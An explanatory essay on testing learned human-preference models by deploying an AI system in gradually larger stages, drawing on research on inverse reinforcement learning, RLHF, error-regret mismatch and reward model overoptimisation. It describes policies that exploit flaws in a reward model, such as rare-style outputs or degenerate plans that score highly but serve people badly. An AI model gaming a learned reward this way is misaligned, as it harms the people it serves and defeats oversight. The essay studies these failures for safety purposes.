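# Validating a learned model of human preferences by deploying it in gradually larger steps

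## What a deployment ladder is and what it is meant to prove

A deployment ladder is a way of introducing an AI system whose goal is a preference model, which here means any estimate of what people want that is inferred from their behaviour, comparisons or corrections. Its operators start the system under conditions they know well, collect human feedback, correct the model, and move to less familiar conditions only when the system passes a test they set in advance. Each deployment is a rung. Some AI companies release their products in stages for related reasons: OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adopts "iterative deployment" as a principle, though it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The ladder's narrower purpose is to find out whether the preference model is right.

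### Inferring what people want

Suppose a developer builds an assistant to manage a family's budget. Nobody in the family can write down a complete rule for weighing restaurant meals against savings, so the assistant has to infer one.

One way to learn people's preferences is to watch what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this to the economic concept of revealed preference. The assistant would record that the family pays rent on the first, avoids restaurants in January and puts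 money aside, and would look for a reward function that would explain this behaviour.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A family that saves money may fear unemployment, want a holiday, or dislike shopping, and in an ordinary month all three motives produce the same bank statement. The developer must also make an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour, usually that people do roughly what is best for them, with some noise. But people depart from this assumption systematically. They weigh a delay starting today more heavily than the same delay a year from now, and many of them avoid risk where the standard methods assume they are indifferent to it. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioural model free of such errors, so they ask how much error the inference can tolerate.

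The other method is to ask for comparisons. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs, to agree with the picks. This is the usual first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models into usable assistants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, treats the practice as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The link between scores and picks is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

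P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Say budget A keeps the weekly dinner out and saves €100 a month, while budget B drops the dinner and saves €300. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a family picks A is 0.73. If 88 families in 100 actually pick A, training will push the gap towards 2, where the formula gives 0.88. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 yield the same prediction as 2 and 1. Two budgets can therefore be ranked from comparisons without establishing whether either is any good.

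A preference model estimates people's true preferences, meaning what the people concerned would endorse if they fully understood the outcome. Nobody observes these preferences, so developers can't check the model's estimates against them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "oracular reward" for the function that would score every output as the people giving feedback really value it. Developers would like to verify that training raised the oracular reward, but they can only verify that it raised the reward model's own score, which may be no evidence of this where the reward model is wrong. New human judgements help, but they are the same kind of evidence the reward model learned from, and the people giving them may not have fully understood the outcome either.

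Human judgements also cover only a tiny fraction of the replies a model can give. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces can produce more than 10^450 different replies of a hundred pieces each, while developers collect thousands to millions of judgements. Many different reward functions fit such a dataset perfectly, and as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, almost all of them misrepresent the oracular reward on replies outside it.

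### Three claims about one model

"The preference model works" can mean any of the following:

1. It predicts people's choices under familiar conditions. Given two monthly budgets like those in its training data, it predicts which one a family will take.
2. It still predicts them after a modest change: the family has a child, or interest rates rise by a point.
3. It is safe to optimise under conditions far from both. A system can search for whatever plan the model scores highest, in circumstances that no family in the data ever met, and the plan will serve people well.

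Moving down this list involves distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations or outputs a model handles and those developers trained or tested it on. Far extrapolation means relying on the model in conditions very far from any that developers have tested. People often mistakenly treat far extrapolation as the modest change repeated a few more times.

Part of the trouble is that a test of prediction averages the model's errors over whatever options turn up, whereas an optimiser selects options with high scores, including some that the model overrates. In the standard form of the training that Chaudhari and colleagues analyse, the final policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is a setting the developer chooses, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An output that the reward model overrates by 3 points therefore gets about 20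 times the relative weight it should when β is 1, and about 400 times when β is 0.5.

The setting β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the starting one. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the starting one, which limits both the damage from a faulty score and the benefit from a correct one.

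A second reason why accuracy in nearby environments does not establish safety in distant ones is that opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour almost equally well. This would hold even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one good (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0). In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next, and in the second they have a very slight effect. An observer who watches an expert in both can explain the behaviour almost perfectly with the exact negative of the true reward, because an agent with so little control behaves much the same whether it is rewarded or punished for being in the good state. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the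 good state or leave, and a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave, even though that reward fitted the first two environments.

The example matters because the two observed environments do differ in the way earlier theory required. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which watching experts pursue the same reward in different environments identifies that reward up to a constant. Those conditions suffice when the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of observations, the environments have to differ substantially.

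Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express the margin as an angle between two environments, which is small when actions have nearly the same consequences in both. A reward learned in one environment carries over to others at a small angle from it, with a bound on the loss that grows with the angle. They also prove a guarantee for every possible environment, but it requires two observed environments at a sufficient angle to each other. Its bound has the squared sine of half that angle in the denominator, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. These are worst-case bounds with large constants, proved for small idealised worlds, so their numbers do not transfer to a budget assistant. However, support for a far extrapolation probably still depends on how much the tested conditions differed from one another, so a hundred near-copies of one condition would add little.

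Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error. For an environment outside the tested set, their bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks in proportion as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the tested environments reveal, so more data from those environments does not reduce it. In one of their simulations, two learners each saw 100 demonstrations. The worst-case loss across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 for the learner confined to a single environment and 0.03 for the learner that could choose among ten diverse ones.

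If every family in the budget assistant's data rents its home, we can't learn from their spending how much people care about building repairs, even if we add ten thousand more tenants. The model could predict tenants' choices very well whatever value it put on maintenance. That value starts to matter when the model is used to budget for a city, which has bridges to maintain.

### The loop

If a jump is dangerous, the natural reply is to climb, and to gather evidence on the way from conditions that the original data left out. The procedure at rung k is a loop:

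1. Deploy policy k, under the conditions and with the permissions of rung k.
2. Collect feedback from the people affected.
3. Test the preference model by comparing its predictions, recorded beforehand, with what people chose or how they judged the results.
4. Retrain the model on the old and new feedback together.
5. Apply the gate, the rule set in advance that decides whether to climb, stay or go back.
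6. On a pass, derive policy k+1 from the retrained model and return to the first step at rung k+1. On a bad failure, roll back: return to an earlier system or permission level.

A gate for the household assistant might require that the model predict at least 80 per cent of families' choices between budgets, and that no family lose money it cannot get back. Setting the gate in advance matters because an operator who has already paid for the next rung will find reasons to accept 76 per cent. One difficulty is that the gate tests the model before retraining, but the next rung uses the retrained model.

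*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an earlier, formal version of the loop, in which an agent acts for one person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour and the agent discards the estimates of the person's preferences that the demonstration rules out. If d numbers describe those preferences, the paper's algorithm makes at most 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks and their order. For ten numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes.

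So correction works, in the sense that the agent eventually stops making mistakes. The bound limits how many mistakes it makes in total, not when it makes them. The agent can complete a long run of similar tasks without a mistake, learn almost nothing from them, and then make a mistake on the next unfamiliar task. Amin and colleagues therefore offer no general guarantee that the agent recovers the person's reward when it can't choose its tasks. When it can choose them freely, it can recover the reward after a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. This is a reason to design rungs that are informative as well as safe, though the informative ones may look odd. In the maze experiments of Villin and colleagues, the selection rule often chose mazes with no route to any goal, because the expert's aimless movement there revealed that all the ordinary squares were worth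 the same.

Amin and colleagues also assume that the person recognises a poor policy on sight. They suggest that a shortfall the person never notices should arguably not count as a mistake. A deployment ladder must count such shortfalls, because its standard is what people would endorse if they understood the policy.

### Four rungs of a budget assistant

Rungs can differ in several ways at once. The situations may be new, the system may optimise harder against the same model, or tasks may run longer before anyone sees the result. The system may also have wider permissions, or its choices may affect more people. Here is one possible ladder for the assistant, with invented figures.

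| Rung | Situations | Plans compared before choosing | Length of a task | Permissions | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One household, ordinary months | 10 | One month | Proposes; the family approves each payment | 4 |
| 2 | 500 households, some in debt or out of work | 100 | One year | Pays bills and moves up to €200 unasked | 1,200 |
| 3 | A city's parks department | 1,000 | One year | Drafts a budget; officials approve each line | 300,000 |
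| 4 | The whole city | 100,000 | Ten years | Signs contracts and borrows within a limit | 300,000 |

The step from rung 2 to rung 3 reduces the assistant's permissions, since it goes back to making proposals, but it is a large step up in every other respect except task length. The people giving feedback are now officials judging on behalf of residents, and the residents disagree with one another. A reward model that gives each output a single score averages over these disagreements and, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, can end up inconsistent with any single person's preferences.

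The step from rung 3 to rung 4 affects nobody new, but the assistant now searches a hundred times as many plans for the one with the highest score. In that search, an error about maintenance could favor a plan that postpones repairs to every bridge, since this frees a great deal of money in the first few years. The feedback that would expose the error arrives late in the decade, after the contracts are signed. Some commitments at this rung may be decisive steps, after which people could no longer correct the result, and no earlier rung can fully rehearse them.

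Calling a step "small" is therefore meaningless without specifying what changes by a small amount. A ladder can add users gradually while increasing optimisation sharply. For example, a developer who halves β between two rungs makes a large change in optimisation without changing anything a customer would notice.

### The question in exact form

Let M(k) be the preference model after retraining on the feedback from rungs 1 to k. The system derives the policy for rung k+1 from M(k). The regret of a policy at a rung is how much worse it does there, by true preferences, than the best available policy. A pass at rung k means that the feedback stayed within the gate's limits. It does not measure regret, because that would require knowing the true preferences, which are unavailable.

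What must be true of the rungs, the feedback and the retraining for passes at rungs 1 to n to make it likely that regret at rung n+1 stays below a stated tolerance? What more must be true for the same passes to support that conclusion about rung n+100, if the operators plan to skip testing at the 99 rungs between?

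## What passing one test shows about a preference model

At rung 2 of the budget assistant's deployment, the operators compare the preference model's recorded predictions with what the 500 households chose. A household's choice is evidence against a candidate model only if that model predicted a different choice, so the value of a pass depends on which other models would have failed.

Suppose three candidate preference models remain. All three give 1 point for each €100 saved. The linear candidate gives a weekly dinner out 2 points. The capped candidate assigns the same points as the linear one, except that further savings earn nothing once a family has €10,000 in the bank. The dinner-loving candidate gives the dinner 4 points.

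| The choice | Linear | Capped | Dinner-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner and €100 saved, or no dinner and €200 saved, with €3,000 in the bank | Dinner (3 to 2) | Dinner (3 to 2) | Dinner (5 to 2) |
| Dinner and €100 saved, or no dinner and €400 saved, with €3,000 in the bank | No dinner (4 to 3) | No dinner (4 to 3) | Dinner (5 to 4) |
| The same two budgets, with €12,000 in the bank | No dinner (4 to 3) | Dinner (2 to 0) | Dinner (5 to 4) |

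The first question barely distinguishes the three candidates, since they all favour the same budget. The second separates the dinner-loving candidate from the other two. People's choices are noisy, so one answer is weak evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, about 73 in 100 families choose the higher-scoring budget when the gap is one point. Each family that skips the dinner therefore multiplies the odds of the linear candidate against the dinner-loving one by 2.7, and each family that takes the dinner divides them by 2.7. If 73 of 100 families skip the dinner, the odds shift towards the linear candidate by a factor of about 10^20.

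The odds between the linear and the capped candidate have not changed. Observing a million more families with small savings would not change them either, because the two candidates give identical predictions for every such family. Their predictions differ in the third row, when the assistant starts managing a richer household or makes a poor one rich. An assistant that follows the linear candidate would then keep the family at home permanently.

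### Rewards that no feedback at the rung can separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of how much feedback can reveal about a reward function. It treats a source of feedback as a function that takes a reward function and returns data. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and even unlimited data can only identify the group. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function in the group leads to the same policy in the place where the system will operate.

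Some differences between a learned reward and the true one leave the best policies the same in every environment. Potential shaping, for example, gives an agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, suitably discounted, when the agent leaves.

Other ambiguity is harmless only until the environment changes. Suppose a homeowner declines flood insurance each year in a town that floods once a century. One reward function gives an uninsured ordinary year 1 point and an uninsured flood −50, so declining is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 on average. Another gives the ordinary year 0 and the flood +49, which also averages 0.49. If the homeowner chooses by average reward, as the standard methods assume, both functions explain every decision equally well. But if the homeowner moves to a river bank that floods every second year, declining insurance is worth −24.5 on average under the first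 function and +24.5 under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that when the training data leave this kind of freedom, a reward function can fit the data perfectly and still assign any value at all to the actions whose consequences have changed. In this example, someone can easily resolve the ambiguity by asking the homeowner how they feel about floods. That is a good reason to collect judgements about outcomes as well as decisions, though someone must first think to ask about floods.

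Developers may also misinterpret the answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: a starting point, a stepping stone that loses 1 point, and a goal that gains many points. People who consider later outcomes when comparing moves will rate the stepping stone highly because it leads to the goal. If the developers treat these ratings as rewards, the best-fitting reward model equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. A policy that maximises this modelled reward stays on the stepping stone forever and receives −1 per step. With the goal set to 13 points and the example's other parameter set to 0.1, the best policy would average +1.

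In the budget assistant example, a mother approves the fees for an evening course because the course leads to a better job. The model wrongly infers that she values paying the fees, so the assistant keeps enrolling her in courses for the rest of her working life. More approvals of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in this error.

### Low average error and high regret

An average may hide an error even where feedback could expose it. Suppose a model scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives a 1 to an action that is really worth 0. If that action appears in 0.1% of test cases and the model scores everything else correctly, its mean error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and it would easily pass a gate set at 80% accuracy. A test of 1,000 cases also has a 37% chance of not including the action at all.

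An optimiser that can choose freely always picks the action with the highest score, which is the worthless one. When the alternative is worth 0.8, the regret is 0.8.

How often the harm occurs depends on how many plans the system compares. Suppose the assistant draws its candidate plans at the same rates as the test cases. If it compares 10 plans, as on rung 1 of the example ladder, the worthless plan is among them in about 1% of decisions, and the average regret is a tolerable 0.008. With 100 plans, the worthless one appears in just under 10% of decisions, and with 1,000, in 63%. With the 100,000 plans of rung 4, it appears in practically every decision. A model can therefore pass on rung 1 and fail badly on rung 4 because of the same error.

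*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its data distribution but the policy optimised for it has large regret. Lukas Fluri, the first author, summarises the theorems on the forum LessWrong. A data distribution describes how often each pair of a situation and an action appears. For a given error limit ε and regret limit L, the distribution is safe if every reward model with average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise. The error limit is a share of the range of true rewards, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

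A theorem shows that if every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any regret limit above zero there is an error limit low enough to make the distribution safe. An error on any pair raises the average error, so as the average approaches zero, the model must approach the true reward everywhere.

The trouble is how low the error has to be. The paper's sufficient limit is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair. For one situation that repeats for ever, it simplifies to

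ε < L × p / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest action. With p at 0.001 and a regret limit of 0.1, the error has to stay below about 0.00007, less than a tenth of the error in the example above. Better mathematics won't help much, since Fluri and colleagues show that the limit is tight up to a factor of √2. For a language model the condition becomes absurd. With more than 10^450 possible replies, the rarest has a probability below 10^−450, and no test can measure an error that small.

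An operator is more likely to choose an error limit before collecting data than after. Meeting a limit chosen this way does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and everything it does makes up less than a share ε of the data. Then there is a reward model that overrates what this policy does, is accurate everywhere else, and still meets the error limit. Optimising that model produces the bad policy.

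Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose developers train the reward model to penalise useful answers to questions about bomb-making. But a useful answer could come in any language or style, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will hardly appear in the data. The reward model can give a high score to a useful answer in one of these rare styles while barely increasing its average error.

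Collecting data more evenly helps only up to a point. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a situation-action pair, then no data distribution is safe. For example, if ε is 0.001 and there are 1,000 separate ways to ruin a family, at least one of them must make up no more than a thousandth of the data.

Without any penalty on the optimiser, the safe distributions are exactly those that satisfy a certain set of linear inequalities. In practice an operator can't use these inequalities to check the coverage, because their coefficients depend on the true reward, and an operator who could compute them would not need a preference model.

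#### With a penalty for moving away

Developers usually constrain the optimiser with a KL penalty. This helps keep rare actions rare, but how much it helps depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the starting policy chooses the worthless action 0.1% of the time and the action worth 0.8 otherwise. Training on the faulty scores raises the worthless action's probability to only about 0.7% when β is 0.1, but to 96% when β is 0.02.

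The protection at the higher setting depends on the scores staying between 0 and 1. If the model can score the worthless action 1.95, the optimised policy chooses it 99% of the time even with β at 0.1, and the mean error is still below 0.002. As an action gets rarer, the extra score it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability. An error large enough to get the action chosen therefore adds less to the average when the action is rarer.

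The general theorems follow the same pattern. Under the positive theorem, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy will have lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best under the penalty. Under the negative theorem, a distribution is unsafe if the weight it gives to the actions of some worst possible policy falls below a threshold. The penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it. A further theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. If every prompt has a bad reply that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give, data sampled from that model are unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts.

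These worst-case results establish that a bad reward model could pass, but not how often training produces one. Lukas Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere, and calls the theorems weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That reading seems fair. In some experiments, true quality falls while the learned score rises, so the mismatch does occur, but the theorems would hold even if it were rare. They do rule out concluding from a low average error alone that an optimiser is safe.

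A single test on fixed data can miss that a preference model overrates a worthless action, if that action is rare in the data. Deploying the model in gradually larger steps can reveal the error, because at each step people see what the policy optimised against the model does. If the policy keeps choosing the worthless action, people can object, and the action is no longer rare in the data.

### A limit on the number of surprises

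The best formal support for that answer is Amin and colleagues' work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from one person's corrections. The person's reward in each task is a sum, θ + R. θ stays constant across tasks and covers things like health, solvency and moral principles, while R is specific to the task and known to the agent. For a self-driving car, R might reward a successful parallel park, while θ penalises boxing in the neighbours. For the budget assistant, R might be the instruction to save for a new boiler by October, and θ the family's lasting attitudes to debt and restaurants.

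The split means that the agent does not have to learn every goal from scratch. It only has to learn the part that people find hard to write down, which is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. It proceeds like this:

1. Enclose all the lists that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a ball stretched in some directions.
2. Act as if the list at the centre of the ellipsoid were the right one.
3. After each surprise, meaning a policy that falls short by more than the tolerance ε, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, keep the half that fits the person's demonstration better, and enclose that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

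The cut never removes the true θ. The agent's policy was at least as good as the demonstrated one under the list at the centre, but the demonstrated policy was better by more than ε under the person's true list. The task reward R is the same in both comparisons and cancels out, so the disagreement must come from θ, and the true θ must lie on the side that the agent keeps.

Each surprise also reduces the remaining uncertainty. With ten numbers to learn (d = 10), every cut removes at least 4.4% of the ellipsoid's volume. No cut removes a list whose entries are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink below a certain floor. The limit of 1,065 surprises is the total possible shrinkage divided by the minimum shrinkage per surprise, and it grows roughly with the square of d.

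No learning algorithm can eliminate surprises. Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows like d log(1/ε) and holds for every algorithm, including randomised ones. In the proof, an adversary asks about one number at a time, always at the midpoint of its remaining range. The learner can do no better than guess, so it gets about half the answers wrong. Every d questions halve the remaining range of all the numbers. For ten numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives about 17 unavoidable surprises. The gap between 17 and 1,065 leaves plenty of room for better algorithms, but a staged deployment that starts with no knowledge of the preferences and uses hard tests should still produce some failures. If it produces none, the tests may have been too easy.

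The guarantee depends on several assumptions that would be hard to meet in a real deployment. Someone must have already listed the d features people care about, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them. If building repairs are missing from the list, no demonstration can add them, and the true reward may lie outside the ellipsoid from the start. The person must recognise every poor policy, have the same θ in every task, and give optimal corrections. The agent must also have an accurate model of how its actions affect the world.

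A person can rarely provide a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues also give a version in which the person demonstrates a single run of good behaviour, starting where the agent went wrong. One run is a noisy sample, so the agent has to collect a batch of runs before each cut. With complete demonstrations, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit for ten numbers from about 1,065 surprises to about 1,570. With single runs, the same change raises the limit more than a hundredfold.

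### Less consistent people, less perfect corrections

Later researchers have tried to avoid assuming an ideal human. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky et al., 2019) lets the reward depend on a context, such as a patient's age and weight. With d context variables and k features, there are d × k weights to learn, and the limit on the number of poor policies grows roughly with the square of d × k. The paper also allows the person giving corrections to vary from one task to the next, which is closer to a deployment with many users.

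The permitted variation is small, however. If the tolerance is a tenth of a policy's largest possible value, each person's weights must lie within 0.0125 of a common standard, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two people who broadly agree about medicine or money could easily differ by more. Belogolovsky and colleagues also note that the ellipsoid method does not extend to deep neural networks, which most reward models are. The other methods they study do extend, but they prove theoretical guarantees only for the linear case.

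Other work measures the total loss from surprises instead of counting them. The learner watches a person choose repeatedly from changing sets of options and predicts each choice. It accumulates regret whenever the option it predicted would have served the person worse than the one they chose. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method whose total regret grows like n ln T, for n unknown weights and T rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. If the person's choices fall short of the best available by a total of Δ, the bound gains a term of order √(Δ n ln T).

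Sakaue and colleagues measure the learner's regret against what the person did, including the mistakes, so their square-root term for human error leaves out part of the loss. Measured by the person's true preferences, the loss also includes the person's own shortfall of Δ. If a family wastes €50 a month because it misunderstands its mortgage, the assistant learns to waste €50 a month, and its regret by this measure is zero.

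When the options have more structure, total regret can stay finite however long the learning goes on. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study choices such as dividing a fixed number of €100 notes among d categories, with a ceiling on each. An allocation is best exactly when moving a single note to another category would not improve it. Every observed choice therefore reveals rankings, for example that the family values a note spent on food more than one spent on clothes. Each wrong prediction gives the learner at least one new ranking. Ten categories have only 45 pairs, so their simplest method makes at most 45 wrong predictions. A refined version keeps total regret on the order of d log d.

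Oki and Sakaue then let up to C of the person's answers be arbitrarily wrong, and the bound grows by a factor of C + 1. The learning algorithm doesn't need C as an input, because it restarts whenever it finds a contradiction in the answers. For example, if the answers rank food above clothes, clothes above travel and travel above food, at least one must be wrong. A gate could use the same check, but it would catch only people who contradict themselves. Someone who misjudges the same thing in the same way every time produces a consistent ranking, and C is then as large as the number of rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

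*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to the ladder's procedure. It starts from a flawed reward function and repeatedly corrects it with human feedback on behaviour from a reference policy and from the best policy for the reward as repaired so far. The paper bounds the cumulative regret, again for a linear reward. The proof requires that both policies could still be optimal given the data and that they differ about as much as any such pair could, so that comparing them is informative. The analysis also assumes that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward, which the paper acknowledges is not guaranteed in practice.

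Each of these results loosens one or two of the original assumptions, but all of their guarantees still assume that the reward is linear in known features. That assumption is the one most in doubt for far extrapolation, where the reward may depend on a feature that nobody included.

### The last surprise can come late

Even if every assumption held, the limit would still not determine when the surprises occur. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) shows how long the first mistake can be delayed, using an example from a different problem. A generator has to produce new sentences of an unknown language, and after each attempt an adversary reveals a correct sentence. The language is one of two that have exactly n sentences in common. A generator that sticks to the common sentences makes no mistake for n steps. At step n + 1 it has run out of them and has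 to guess, and the adversary can always make the guess wrong. The generator makes only one mistake in total, however large n is.

The linear and capped candidates for the budget assistant behave like those two languages. They agree until a family's savings reach €10,000. If the operators deploy to families with less than that for 50 rungs, they will record 50 passes and then meet the surprise on rung 51. This is consistent with the limit of Amin and colleagues, which allows up to 1,065 surprises.

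For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and colleagues show that one algorithm can keep both the number of mistakes and the time of the last mistake as low as possible in general terms. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most ten mistakes, the last no later than a time set by the largest finite overlap between candidates, which measures how long different candidates can agree. For an infinite list, the two aims conflict. An algorithm can limit its mistakes to the logarithm of the true language's position on the list, but only by giving up the best known guarantees about when the mistakes stop.

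A ladder's operators would need to know the equivalent of that overlap, which is the number of rungs on which the surviving preference models agree before they diverge. Anyone can read this number from a table of three candidates, but when the reward model is a neural network, nobody has a list of the remaining candidates or knows where they diverge. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could surprise the person any more, the agent must know θ to within ε. But an agent that does not choose its tasks cannot bring about that state, and a run of passes looks the same whether or not the agent has reached it.

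The count also gives every surprise the same weight. On rung 1, a surprise means a month of bad restaurant decisions for a family, which the family vetoes anyway. On rung 4, the assistant can sign contracts and borrow money for a city, so the same error could do much more harm, but it still counts as one surprise.

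## What happens when the reward model is retrained at every step

For years, developers of language models have run a version of the deployment ladder called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each round, they train a policy and then retrain the reward model. This version has the advantage that researchers have measured it, but it is narrow. Successive policies mostly serve the same kinds of request, so the rounds differ mainly in how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point, which increases each time.

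### Why developers began to retrain

Chaudhari and colleagues cite an example from 2020, and call the procedure effective but expensive and slow. The best-known early account is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They noticed that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and blamed a lack of data. Most of the comparisons came from weaker models, so the reward models were trained on few very good replies. But those are the replies that a policy trained to score highly produces. To fill the gap, they used their best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture.

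More comparisons from the old policy might not have solved the problem. If a reward model cannot represent people's judgements exactly, training finds the approximation that best fits the replies in the data, and a different set of replies would lead to a different one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the process can then miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the original distribution.

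Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test of retraining. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of early models' outputs. They trained another using the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of three sources, including policies from earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement came from the sources of the comparisons.

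However, asking crowdworkers the same question about newer models cannot supply information that the question leaves out. Some of the team's early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to their data on harmful requests, for which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies. These comparisons showed what to avoid but almost nothing about what a skilful reply would look like.

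*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar loop at Meta. The developers collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before training each new version, they collected comparisons of the latest version's outputs, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on replies unlike those in its training data.

The third version of the language model was worse than its predecessors at writing poems that rhyme. It had learned only from the second version's samples. The developers then started including the best samples from all earlier versions, and report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures. An operator who tests each step only on what is new at that step could easily miss such a loss.

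Iterated training also complicates the gate. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' outputs, 70% for an improved set, and 67% for outputs of the policies from later rounds. They interpret the fall as a sign of progress, since two good replies are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. *Llama 2* supports that reading. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators about 81% of the time when they considered one reply significantly better, and about 55% when they considered the difference negligible.

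A rule that requires 80% accuracy at every step could therefore stop a rollout because its policies were improving. But accuracy also falls when a reward model fails on unfamiliar replies, and evaluators can't tell the two causes apart from the percentage alone. One remedy would be to have several people judge each pair of replies and compare the reward model's accuracy with how often the people agree with each other.

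### How much optimisation one reward model can take

Within a single round, optimising a policy against a reward model first serves people's true preferences better, then worse. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the reward model's score keeps rising but true preferences are served worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

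They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score approximately follows one of two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues associate a with the share of the score that reflects real quality. Selecting for high scores also selects for noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, each extra point of score brings 0.75 points of real improvement on average. This noise makes optimisation less productive but not harmful. The constant b makes the curve turn down, and it mostly reflects the reward model's failures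 on replies unlike those it was trained on.

On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.05, the true reward is 2.55 at d = 3, peaks at 5 when d = 10, and is back to 0 at d = 20. A developer who stopped at d = 3 would see the reward rising almost in a straight line. These values were chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 3 by best-of-n already takes about 22,000 replies per prompt, and reaching d = 10 would take about 10^44.

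#### Foreseeing the peak from the early rungs

Suppose the developer knows that the first formula is correct and measures the true reward at d = 1 and d = 3. The correct values are 0.95 and 2.55, which put the peak at d = 10. If the second measurement is 2.65 instead, an error of 4%, the predicted peak moves to almost d = 15, where the true reward has dropped to about 3.9. If it is 2.45, the predicted peak is at d = 7.6. If the two measurements are 0.85 and 2.65, each wrong by 0.1, the fitted curve never turns down.

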